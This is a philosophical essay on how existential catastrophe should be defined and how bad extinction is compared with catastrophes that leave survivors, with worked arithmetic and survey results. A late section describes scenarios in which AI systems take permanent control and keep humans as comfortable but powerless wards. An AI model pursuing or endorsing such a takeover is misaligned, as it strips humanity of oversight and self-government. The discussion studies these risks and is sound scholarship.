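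If people did escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the escape an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They could still call the takeover an existential catastrophe, even though humanity recovered. This is awkward under Bostrom's definition, which requires the loss to be permanent.

Potential might also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. But this reading excludes many of the disasters that worry people, including permanent dictatorship, because they involve humanity acting badly. Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood simply as expected value.

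### Where the values come in

Applying the inequality requires first deciding how good the possible futures are. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about and want in the world, so each person can decide what counts. Suppose people were sure of a thriving future with intact coasts, then learned that the coasts would be lost to the sea. The loss of value would be zero by Tom's weights and 80 percent by Mara's original weights. An 80 percent loss is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent, but not if it is 90 percent.

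Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that the formula for expected loss keeps likelihood apart from severity but contains no agreed value for humanity's future.

Using extinction as the measure is also a value judgment. Some people think humanity's early end would not be very bad, or would even be good, because of their views on the ethics of creating new people, the weight of suffering, or the harm humans do to other animals. Suppose someone thinks immediate extinction would raise expected value by 50 units. The loss from extinction is then −50, and with α at 50 percent, the right-hand side of the inequality is −25. Eating breakfast, which doesn't change expected value, counts as an existential catastrophe because its loss of 0 is greater than −25, while extinction doesn't count because −50 is less than −25.

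Greaves recognizes that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad, which she assumes for simplicity. She thinks people who disagree would still have a use for the concept, since they would probably want it to cover a permanent totalitarian takeover. They would need a different benchmark, which would depend on why they don't think extinction is so bad. Someone concerned about harm to animals, for example, could measure losses against the value of human lives alone. She leaves the other cases open.

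### Would a purely descriptive definition be better?

Bostrom's concept is already partly descriptive. In *Existential Risk*, the online text of the 2013 paper, he divides existential risks into four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that irreversibly limits it to a small part of the value it could have achieved.
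- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them.

Bostrom says the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, while those for flawed realization and subsequent ruination involve value judgments. His definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad, and one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. He compares the concept to democracy. Anyone can see that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy, but harder cases may require value judgments.

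The stagnation class shows that a descriptive criterion can still depend on values. An observer could check whether a civilization had reached technological maturity without deciding whether that was desirable. But Bostrom includes stagnation because he thinks mature technology could allow astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Someone who placed no value on creating those lives might see little reason to group a peaceful, unambitious civilization with extinction.

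Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. It could make existential risk easier to discuss in some scientific settings where people discourage explicit talk of good and bad. It would also let people with different values agree that a certain dictatorship was an existential catastrophe and argue only about how bad that was.

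Greaves doubts that either advantage is decisive. Researchers can use value judgments to choose which events to study, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, and then study them in mostly descriptive terms. A descriptive definition also doesn't remove the disagreement, because people who might have argued about which events qualify will argue about how bad the qualifying events are. She doesn't think one argument is clearly more useful than the other. Apart from extinction, she knows of no existing definition that is purely descriptive.

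Greaves does see a use for adding descriptive conditions to a definition based on value. In one hypothetical case, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. This could lower expected value as much as extinction would. Since no realistic existential risk takes this form, Greaves is willing to exclude it by requiring the loss to be permanent. Her preferred definition is an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She acknowledges that narrowing a definition this way relies on one's own beliefs about which cases matter. People whose main concern is preventing suffering might well want the definition to include the sadist case.

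Others would rather use the word only for extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that writers on AI often use "catastrophic" and "existential" without distinguishing them, and proposes that existential risk should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also recommend saying "extinction risk" where that is enough, because everyone understands it. Narrowing the definition would prevent a lot of confusion, but permanent dictatorship would then need another name, and people would still have to decide how much effort to put into preventing it.

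### Who chooses the values?

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field has built contested values into its definitions. In Bostrom's definition, technological maturity is the goal. Ord's refers only to "potential", but they think this neutral wording only hides the values. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp find no explanation of why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They credit Bostrom with being open about his values, which makes those values easier to reject.

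They also find a problem in Ord's plan. He suggests that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. But people can't tell which risks threaten humanity's potential until they have some idea of what it is. A transhumanist might see slower technological progress as a threat, while other people see the danger in speeding it up.

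Cremer and Kemp concede part of Ord's likely reply. They accept that almost nobody wants certain futures, such as a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would rule out many kinds of good future. They expect most people to agree that humanity should avoid extinction, but they expect much less agreement on anything beyond that.

They also complain that the definitions are too vague for two researchers to apply them and get the same result, because they don't specify how severe, or how likely to be permanent, the destruction must be. Greaves's inequality partly addresses this. It represents severity by a number, α, and includes the chance of recovery in the expected value, but she doesn't say what α should be.

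A definition can't easily avoid both imposing values and being vague. If it specifies exactly which losses count, as Bostrom's does with stagnation, people who care about other things can reasonably object. If it lets users supply their own values, as the expected-value definition does, their answers will differ. The objection about imposing values is therefore strongest against Bostrom's definition, and the objection about vagueness applies more to Ord's.

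As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp would divide the field into four areas, which keep ethics apart from the study of risk:

- Extinction ethics: how good or bad human extinction would be.
- Existential ethics: how good different forms of society would be, and therefore what would count as an existential risk.
- Catastrophic risks: what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are.
- Extinction risks: what makes human extinction more likely, including global catastrophes.

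Scientists could then estimate the chance of extinction without first settling what humanity's potential is. This would also help avoid confusion, because journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's 1 in 6 estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp want the public to be consulted about values, citizens' assemblies to review policies for reducing the risks, and ordinary citizens to approve those policies. They admit that risk analysis will always depend partly on values.

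In practice this is close to Greaves's suggestion that researchers study particular events in descriptive terms. The main difference is that Greaves would use a judgment of value to choose the events, whereas Cremer and Kemp would let scientists begin with extinction and global catastrophes. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people might be neither, so nobody would estimate its likelihood until the people studying existential ethics had identified it as an event to study.

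Cremer and Kemp's paper got a mixed response on the Effective Altruism Forum. William MacAskill, who had only skimmed it, offered to fund further criticism of the movement's ideas. One reader complained that the paper often made claims without arguing for them, and that it ignored how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. It is hard, but experts who speak for future generations haven't consulted them either.

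Readers also argued about whether a future without industry could be acceptable. One critic called it abhorrent, citing infant and child mortality of 48.6 percent. A defender of the paper answered that such a future is tolerable under some moral codes and not under others, which was the paper's point. Nearly everyone would agree that so many child deaths would be terrible, but on Greaves's definition the future would be an existential catastrophe only if it lost a large fraction of the value that extinction would lose. People who think those lives would still be worth living could deny that it would.

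*Technocracy vs populism* raises a different objection, arguing that giving the public more influence over decisions lowers the expected value of those decisions on average. Cremer and Kemp cite theoretical work and computer simulations in which diverse groups solved problems more accurately than less diverse groups with better individual members. Experts may still forecast better in some fields, but calculating an expected value also requires deciding how much each outcome is worth. A specialist in dictatorships might predict how long one would last better than a citizens' assembly could, but has no special authority on how much freedom is worth.

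## Is extinction much worse than a catastrophe with survivors?

Greaves measures other catastrophes against extinction, which works only if extinction would be extremely bad. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be worse than a catastrophe with survivors, but they disagree about how much worse.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks readers to compare three outcomes:

- Peace.
- A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people.
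- A nuclear war that kills everyone.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. His reason was that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed. The survivors of the 99 percent war could still continue that history.

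Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret all the happiness that extinction prevents. People who care more about science, art and progress toward a just world would regret losing the highest achievements, which are probably still to come. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

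### Counting the lives

If 8 billion people are alive, a war that kills 99 percent of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add another 80 million. If only these deaths count, killing the first 99 percent is 99 times as bad as killing the last 1 percent.

Counting future lives reverses the result. Bostrom conservatively estimates that there could still be 10^16 human lives of normal length. A population of one billion, with each person living 100 years, would reach that number in a billion years. If the survivors of the 99 percent war were certain to recover and achieve this future, killing them too would mean the loss of about 1.3 million times as many lives as the war had already taken. Matthew Rendall, who writes on population ethics, quotes a similar estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse".

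That ratio depends on recovery being certain. Suppose the survivors recover with probability *r*, and otherwise die out without many descendants. The 99 percent war then destroys part of the expected future by itself:

loss from killing the first 99 percent = 7.92 billion + (1 − *r*) × 10^16

extra loss from killing the last 1 percent = 80 million + *r* × 10^16

| Chance of recovery | Lives lost by killing the first 99% | Extra lives lost by killing the last 1% | Which loss is greater? |
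|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.9 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^16 | the last 1%, by 1.3 million times |
| 99% | 1.0 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^15 | the last 1%, by 99 times |
| 90% | 1.0 × 10^15 | 9.0 × 10^15 | the last 1%, by 9 times |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^15 | about equal |
| 10% | 9.0 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^15 | the first 99%, by 9 times |

Even a 1 percent chance that the survivors never recover reduces the ratio from over a million to 99. Someone could share all of Parfit's values and still reject his conclusion because they think the survivors would probably not recover.

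Giving future lives less weight makes little difference if the weight is the same for all of them. If recovery is certain, killing the last 1 percent is still worse than killing the first 99 percent as long as a future life counts for more than about 1/1,300,000 of a present one. If future lives have no weight, only the deaths count, and killing the first 99 percent is again 99 times as bad.

A weight that shrinks with time has a much larger effect. Spread evenly over a billion years, 10^16 lives come to 10 million new lives a year. If each counts for 1 percent less for every year of delay, the future is worth about 1 billion present lives, and killing the first 99 percent of people is worse than killing the last 1 percent. If the reduction is 0.1 percent a year, the future is worth about 10 billion present lives, and killing the last 1 percent is slightly worse.

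One reason to discount the future is that humanity may go extinct before it arrives. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, models how this risk affects people's patience. People's own mortality makes them less patient, but having children can partly offset the effect. The risk of human extinction made people less patient in every scenario the paper considered. That risk also lowers the stakes in Parfit's comparison, because preventing one extinction achieves less if another is likely to follow. With a constant one-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, the expected number of future lives falls from 10^16 to about 100 billion, only 13 times the number of people killed in the 99 percent war.

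### Does it matter if people are never born?

The most controversial step in the calculation is counting people who never exist as a loss. Totalists accept this step because they think the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, so the absence of a happy life makes the outcome worse by as much welfare as that life would have added.

Totalism leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. However good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit wanted to avoid this while still holding that extinction would be terrible. He considered a view that limits how much value extra happy people can add in any period but does not limit how bad suffering can be. On this view, though, a tiny proportion of miserable lives in a large enough population can outweigh everyone else's happiness.

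Parfit also considered giving positive value only to lives above some level of quality. But then a future with one miserable person for every ten billion whose lives were good, but slightly below that level, would be worse than no future people at all. He found this implausible too, and admitted he had not found a theory that avoided all the problems. He was more confident in his judgment about the two wars than in any general theory that could explain it.

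On person-affecting views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. In *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2020), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. As a contractualist, she judges acts, roughly, by whether people could reasonably object to the principles that permit them. She argues that only the pain, death and trauma count. On this view, the 99 percent war does nearly all the damage that extinction would, and it also leaves 80 million people to suffer the aftermath.

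In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek object to her assumption that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to be born. Parfit thought people could reasonably disagree about whether bringing someone into a life worth living benefits that person.

Defenders of person-affecting views have to explain why we should avoid creating miserable people if we have no reason to create happy ones. They usually answer that if we create miserable people, those people will have a complaint, whereas if we don't create happy people, nobody exists to complain. A totalist would reply that an outcome can be worse even if nobody has a complaint about it.

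### Is humanity worth preserving for its own sake?

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them painfully and too soon. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the main difference seems to be whether others survive them. One explanation of why this matters is the number of good lives still to come. Another is that humanity is itself valuable and we should conserve it.

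*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) discusses three theories on which humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people. Johann Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great art and natural wonders are. Samuel Scheffler thinks humanity's value gives us reason to extend the chain of generations under conditions in which people can flourish. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that we would wrong past people who made sacrifices for their descendants if no descendants lived to benefit.

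These theories can support Parfit's verdict on the wars without counting any unborn lives. After a war that killed 99 percent of people, the survivors could still continue humanity and make their ancestors' sacrifices worthwhile. Killing the survivors too would end both possibilities, which may be worse than the deaths of the 99 percent. But the theories do not put a number on this loss that could be compared with those deaths.

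Fanciullo objects that the extra value can conflict with welfare. If every life in a future were barely worth living, and the lives were made barely *not* worth living one at a time, total welfare would eventually fall below zero, say to −50 units. If humanity's survival is worth 100 units in itself, this future would still be better than extinction, although the lives in it are bad on balance. Proponents could say that the extra value disappears whenever total welfare is negative, but Fanciullo considers such restrictions arbitrary. He concludes that the value of humanity's future is only the total welfare of the people in it.

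Parents might reasonably want their community to continue through a generation in which life was slightly bad on balance, so a modest extra value seems defensible. A value large enough to justify endless misery is much harder to defend, and Fanciullo expects that proponents would not want to defend it.

There is some evidence that ordinary people value humanity's continuation separately from welfare. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare futures with the same total population and happiness, between which a totalist would be indifferent. People preferred a longer future with fewer people alive at a time, such as 1 million for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more people alive at a time, such as 1 billion for 300 years.

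### Could extinction be an improvement?

People who prioritize reducing suffering may agree that all the deaths in a war would be terrible and still not regret the loss of future generations. Suppose one in every thousand future people has a miserable life, and preventing one such life matters more than creating 999 happy ones. The future then has negative value, and the larger it is, the worse it is. Someone with this view might think extinction would be better than the 99 percent war, because the harm of 80 million more deaths could be smaller than the suffering that extinction would prevent. That judgment changes the order of Parfit's three outcomes as well as the size of the differences between them.

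The conclusion also depends on what would happen without humans. Wild animals would go on suffering, and humans might one day have been able to help them. Someone who cares most about suffering therefore has to predict how much there would be with and without humans before deciding whether to regret extinction.

Some people welcome extinction more directly. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, wants people to stop having children. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a future in which wishes for humanity's destruction become more common, and lists four motives:

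- Justice for genocide, oppression or harm to the environment.
- A fresh start in which AI, free of humanity's flaws, replaces humans.
- An end to human unhappiness.
- A desire for the greatest possible power over others.

People who want justice, successors or an end to unhappiness are making claims about what would be good, which others can dispute. The desire for power is only a possible motive for killing everyone. Even a person who thinks a world without humans would be better can consistently oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

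### What if only the average matters?

Average utilitarians judge an outcome by average welfare, so the number of future people might seem irrelevant to them. Parfit thought average utilitarianism had absurd implications. It implies that if Adam and Eve had wonderful lives, adding a billion billion people whose lives were almost as good would make the world worse by lowering the average. It also implies that whether to have a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and Parfit thought research in Egyptology could not be relevant to that decision.

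*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that the size of the future can matter a great deal even on this view. An axiology, or theory of which states of the world are better than others, is additive if a world's value is the sum of separate contributions from each individual. Totalism is additive, but average utilitarianism is not. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1. A totalist would rather add enough people with a welfare of 1.5 than raise everyone's welfare to 2, while an average utilitarian would rather raise everyone's welfare, however many people could be added.

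Tarsney and Thomas's argument relies on what they call the background population, meaning individuals whose existence and welfare do not depend on our choice. It includes past people and animals, and possibly distant aliens. Let the background have *Z* members with average welfare *z*, and let a possible future have *F* members with average welfare *f*. Leaving out the present generation, adding the future changes the overall average by

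*F*(*f* − *z*)/(*Z* + *F*).

If the future population is far larger than the background population, the change in the average is roughly *f* − *z*, and adding more future people hardly affects it. But if the background population is far larger, the change is roughly *F*(*f* − *z*)/*Z*, so doubling the number of future people roughly doubles the gain. In that case, an average utilitarian makes nearly the same choices as someone who adds up how far each life is above a fixed level, *z*.

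The background is probably very large. Tarsney and Thomas count only mammals since the dinosaurs died out, and give each one less weight than a human because it has fewer cortical neurons and a shorter life. The total is still equivalent to about 2 × 10^13 humans, thousands of times the number alive now.

As an illustration, they suppose that 10^17 future people would have an average welfare of 2, and compare the value of saving that future with that of raising the welfare of 10 billion present people from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, saving the future is only about twice as valuable to an average utilitarian. With 10^13 background individuals at an average welfare of 0, it is about 4,000 times as valuable. With 10^20, it is about 40 million times as valuable, though a background population that large would take something like a thousand other civilizations as large as ours might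 become.

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for views on which each extra life adds less than the last, and for several views that care about equality. But an average utilitarian should prefer extinction if most of the background consists of aliens who are far happier than our descendants would be, because our descendants would lower the average. Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge that any estimate of the background's welfare is very speculative.

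An average utilitarian could refuse to count individuals whom our choices cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead two people at different times to work against each other, even if they have the same values and information. Parfit's remark about Egyptology suggests that past lives should not matter, but anyone who finds it convincing also has a reason to give up averaging altogether. The results do not apply to person-affecting views, on which adding happy people does not make an outcome better.

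### How do most people judge the comparison?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion, using British, American and student samples totaling 2,507 people. The researchers compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80 percent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible, and avoided the word "peace" because of its pleasant associations.

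Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues call extinction "uniquely bad" for a participant who thought killing the last 20 percent was worse than killing the first 80. The percentages who did so in each version of the question were:

| Version | What changed | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
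|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | nothing | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animals | the victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | people cannot have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | survivors recover and have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. That explanation fits the higher figures for zebras, whose deaths probably upset people less, and for sterilization. But the American sterilization result was not quite statistically significant, so it supports the explanation less strongly than the British one does.

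The utopia version changed several things at once: it described a future without war, crime or sadness, guaranteed recovery to the original population, and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In a talk about the experiments, Schubert called this a very strong manipulation and said that a milder version might have persuaded fewer people. Some participants may have changed their answers because they now expected recovery, which the arithmetic above suggests is a good reason to change them.

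Expectations about the future seem to matter. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. When respondents were asked whether adding a happy person makes the world better, their mean answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint of 4, so on average they were not committed totalists.

The sample of people focused on existential risk was small, with 71 participants recruited through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and related social media groups. Schubert and colleagues suggest that believing extinction is uniquely bad may motivate people to work on preventing it. Joining such groups may also lead people to that belief, because they are likely to encounter Parfit's argument there.

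Newer surveys support the finding that most people think extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked about extinction within the next 100 years:

| Sample | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 2023 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| US, 2024 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

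In these surveys, people's priorities depended heavily on how they were asked, though the surveys did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In the 2022 survey, 62.7 percent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority". But when the 2024 participants ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Another group of Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to reason with expected values, but afterward gave extinction no higher priority than an untrained group did.

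### What can these answers show about ethics?

Majority opinion in the surveys can't settle which of Parfit's differences is greater. Most British respondents disagreed with him in the control version and agreed with him in the utopia version. In a blog post about the experiments, Schubert says people's views on the question may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have not thought much about it.

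Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they reflected more carefully. In the British and American experiments, participants who did better on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is weak evidence, because careful thinkers can make moral mistakes, and the higher and lower scorers may have differed in other ways.

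The reminder in the salience version was also one-sided. It covered humanity's possible future, but not the victims' pain or the doubts about whether unborn people can lose anything. When asked about a version that emphasized suffering, Schubert said the researchers had not considered one. Until somebody tests that version, we can't tell how much of the change came from better reflection and how much from a hint about what to think.

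Explaining an intuition does not show that it is mistaken. Most participants may have focused on the victims because they forgot about the future, but Finneron-Burns focuses on them because she argues that only existing people can object. Moral philosophers use intuitions as evidence, and Parfit often does so, but an intuition that changes after a brief reminder is poor evidence for either side.

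The surveys are more useful for finding out why people disagree. If someone changes sides after learning that the survivors will recover, the disagreement was at least partly about facts. Someone who still thinks killing the first 80 percent is worse than killing the remaining 20 percent, even when survival guarantees a wonderful future, probably gives little weight to people who don't yet exist.

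### Are some extinctions worse than others?

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes between going extinct and being extinct. Going extinct is a process that people experience, and it could be violent or peaceful. Being extinct is the condition of the world afterward. Two equally complete extinctions can therefore differ greatly in how bad they are.

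| How humanity ends | Harm to existing people | Loss of total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A war kills everyone | 8 billion early deaths | those deaths and the whole future |
| Everyone becomes infertile, and the last generation lives out its life | unwanted childlessness, and old age with nobody younger to help | almost as great as in the war |
| Everyone freely decides not to have children | perhaps only the hardships of old age | almost as great as in the war |
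| Humans gradually die out, and equally happy successors replace them | perhaps none | none |
| A war kills everyone when the only alternative was endless misery | 8 billion early deaths | none; survival would have been worse |

Totalists and people with person-affecting views disagree most about voluntary extinction. If the future would have held 10^16 good lives, the 8 billion early deaths in the war are less than a millionth of the total loss, so to a totalist it hardly matters whether humanity ends by massacre or by choice. That difference is almost all that matters to someone who counts only harm to existing people. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, which invited philosophers to take a survey, raises both fully voluntary extinction and replacement by a new species.

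Most people seem to care about how extinction happens, but not only about that. Coleman and colleagues found that participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average thought extinction was bad even without suffering. Most had been imagining a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. A survey that asks about "human extinction" without specifying how it happens therefore mostly measures opinions about one of its worst forms.

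*'Humanity'*, a paper on the meaning of the word, argues that whether we should prevent extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, which depends on what we value about humans. Greaves could accept successors who shared our intelligence and sentience, but someone who values this particular species and its history could not accept them, however happy they were.

Tom gave all his weight to human survival, so he scores each of these endings 0. If he thinks a massacre would be worse than a peaceful last generation, he must care about something besides survival.

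## Can humanity survive and still be doomed?

Tom counts any future with humans in it as a success. Other people would call some of those futures doom. For example, humans might live comfortably but without power under AI, endure a permanent tyranny or great suffering, or live well in a world far worse than the best one they could have had.

### Comfort without control

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post about AI, describes a future in which AI systems hold power permanently but let people live well. The AIs would need to care only slightly about human welfare, because keeping people comfortable would take so few of their resources. Humans would get a tiny part of the resources of space and never have a say in how the rest is used.

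Some writers treat human survival under AI control as a catastrophe equal to extinction. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, treats permanent disempowerment as the main danger and extinction as one example of it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans as we have conserved giant pandas. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives.

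Others think losing control matters less. Most respondents in the small forum poll on AI did not count disempowerment as doom. *Levels of Doom* describes "successionists", who want superintelligence for its own sake. They may consider the difference between disempowerment and an ideal human future unimportant, and may even accept some risk of extinction.

Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, described a similar split in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026. On what he calls a "humanity forever" view, a great future must be recognizably human in its values, so a world run by AI successors may seem empty even if they reflect carefully on morality. On a "worthy successor" view, a great future must differ radically from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge.

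Suppose humans live identical comfortable lives in two worlds. In one, the AIs fill the galaxies with paperclips, and in the other, with minds that have friendships and make art. Someone with a "humanity forever" view could call both worlds doom, someone with a "worthy successor" view could call only the paperclip world doom, and Tom would call neither doom.

Comfortable disempowerment differs from the situation of most people today, who have almost no influence over the world's direction but don't feel doomed. Humanity can still change course, and its comfort doesn't depend on the permanent goodwill of a more powerful species. To someone who values self-government, losing this would be like life imprisonment, however pleasant the conditions. A person who values only happiness would not object as long as the AIs remained kind.

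### Tyranny and mass suffering

A lock-in is a state of the world that is very unlikely to be reversed once it is reached. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that advanced AI could make several arrangements permanent, including a world government, the legal rights of digital minds, and the division of resources in space.

Lock-in need not be bad. The paper describes an immortal dictator with a perfectly stable regime. The dictator's world could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. The authors see no reason to expect such a ruler to become good over time. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

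A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, doubts that even an AI with fixed values would preserve the same regime forever. The AI would keep gathering evidence, which could change its plans and even what the concepts in its goals mean. Rational agents also sometimes act at random, and over a long enough period a random act might let people escape. Even if a tyranny would not be permanent, it could still last long enough to ruin the lives of thousands of generations.

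Almost nobody defends a cruel and permanent tyranny, so people who refuse to call it doom usually define the word narrowly. People disagree more about whether such a tyranny, or the cosmic suffering that s-risks involve, could be worse than extinction. *When has the world ever been net positive* asks whether humanity is more likely to multiply suffering than to end it. The essay rejects killing anyone, but raises the possibility that people should let extinction happen.

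The ranking depends on how much suffering counts against happiness. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of equally large goods. Suppose one tenth of all experience in some future is bad and the rest is equally intense but good. With a weight of 4, the future is worth

0.9 − (4 × 0.1) = 0.5,

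so it is better than extinction. With a weight of 10, it is worth 0.9 − (10 × 0.1) = −0.1, so extinction would be better. Both weights are within MacAskill's range.

The same reader of *Against Maxipok* also argues that vast numbers of lives worse than death are unlikely, because people living them could choose to die. The reader makes an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates to threaten people who care about it. The argument also fails for anyone who can't make that choice, which could include prisoners and digital minds whose owners decide when they run. It already fails for farmed animals. MacAskill and Moorhouse say tens of billions of them live in misery every year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries.

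### Surviving times Flourishing

A future can also be pleasant and still lose most of the value it could have had. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the opening essay of MacAskill's series, divides the problem into surviving and flourishing. Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes that would leave the future almost worthless. Flourishing is how good the future will be if humanity avoids them.

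MacAskill (2026), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, derives a formula from this division. Value here means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction has a value of 0, and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, has a value of 1. The derivation then takes three steps:

- Divide possible futures by whether humanity survives this century. If it doesn't, the long-run future contributes almost nothing to expected value.
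- Divide the remaining futures by whether humanity also survives for something like the next billion years. If almost all potential value is in the distant future, those in which it dies out sooner also contribute almost nothing.
- Assume that nothing people do now affects the chance of surviving those later centuries. That chance then multiplies the value of every option equally, so it can be dropped without changing which option is best.

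What remains is

expected value ≈ S × F,

where S is the probability of Surviving this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives both periods.

In this model, humanity can fail to "survive" while billions of people are still alive. MacAskill counts humanity as not surviving if something essentially guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. Extinction usually meets this test, and so does the panda scenario if the AIs do nothing worthwhile with everything else. MacAskill also considers requiring a value of exactly zero, but an AI takeover would probably produce a future with at least some value, so preventing one would then count as work on Flourishing. That would be confusing, because people who work on existential risk usually count a takeover by valueless AI as an existential catastrophe.

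MacAskill admits that the test gives some odd results. Some AI takeovers and human coups may count as failing to survive, while others only lower F. He considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that distinction too blurry. The formula would also stop working under that division, because a future without human control could have considerable value.

MacAskill's main example sets the chance of survival (S) at 0.8 and the value of the future if humanity survives (F) at 0.1, which he says is close to his own view. The future's expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising S to 1 would add 0.02, while raising F to 1 would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F to just 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

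In general, the ratio of the two possible gains is

S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)].

| S | F | Gain from raising S to 1 | Gain from raising F to 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

The essays' ratios are correct, but one of MacAskill's tables has an error. It is supposed to show the gain from solving 1 percent of each problem, but the last row gives the gains from solving all of each problem. The entries should be 0.000001 and 0.009801, which have the same ratio as the printed ones.

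The ratio is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. Someone who expects only a 5 percent chance of survival, but a future worth 10 percent of the best possible one if humanity survives, would find more at stake in survival than in Flourishing. The ratio measures only how much value is missing, not whether anyone can recover it. MacAskill thinks that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it will probably be because progress is too difficult.

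He also argues that the worlds people save from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 0.19 and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 0.01 and a 38 percent risk. The average risk is 20 percent and the average F is 0.1, as in the main example. But if people learn that they have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they saved then has an expected value of only

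(0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.19) = 0.019,
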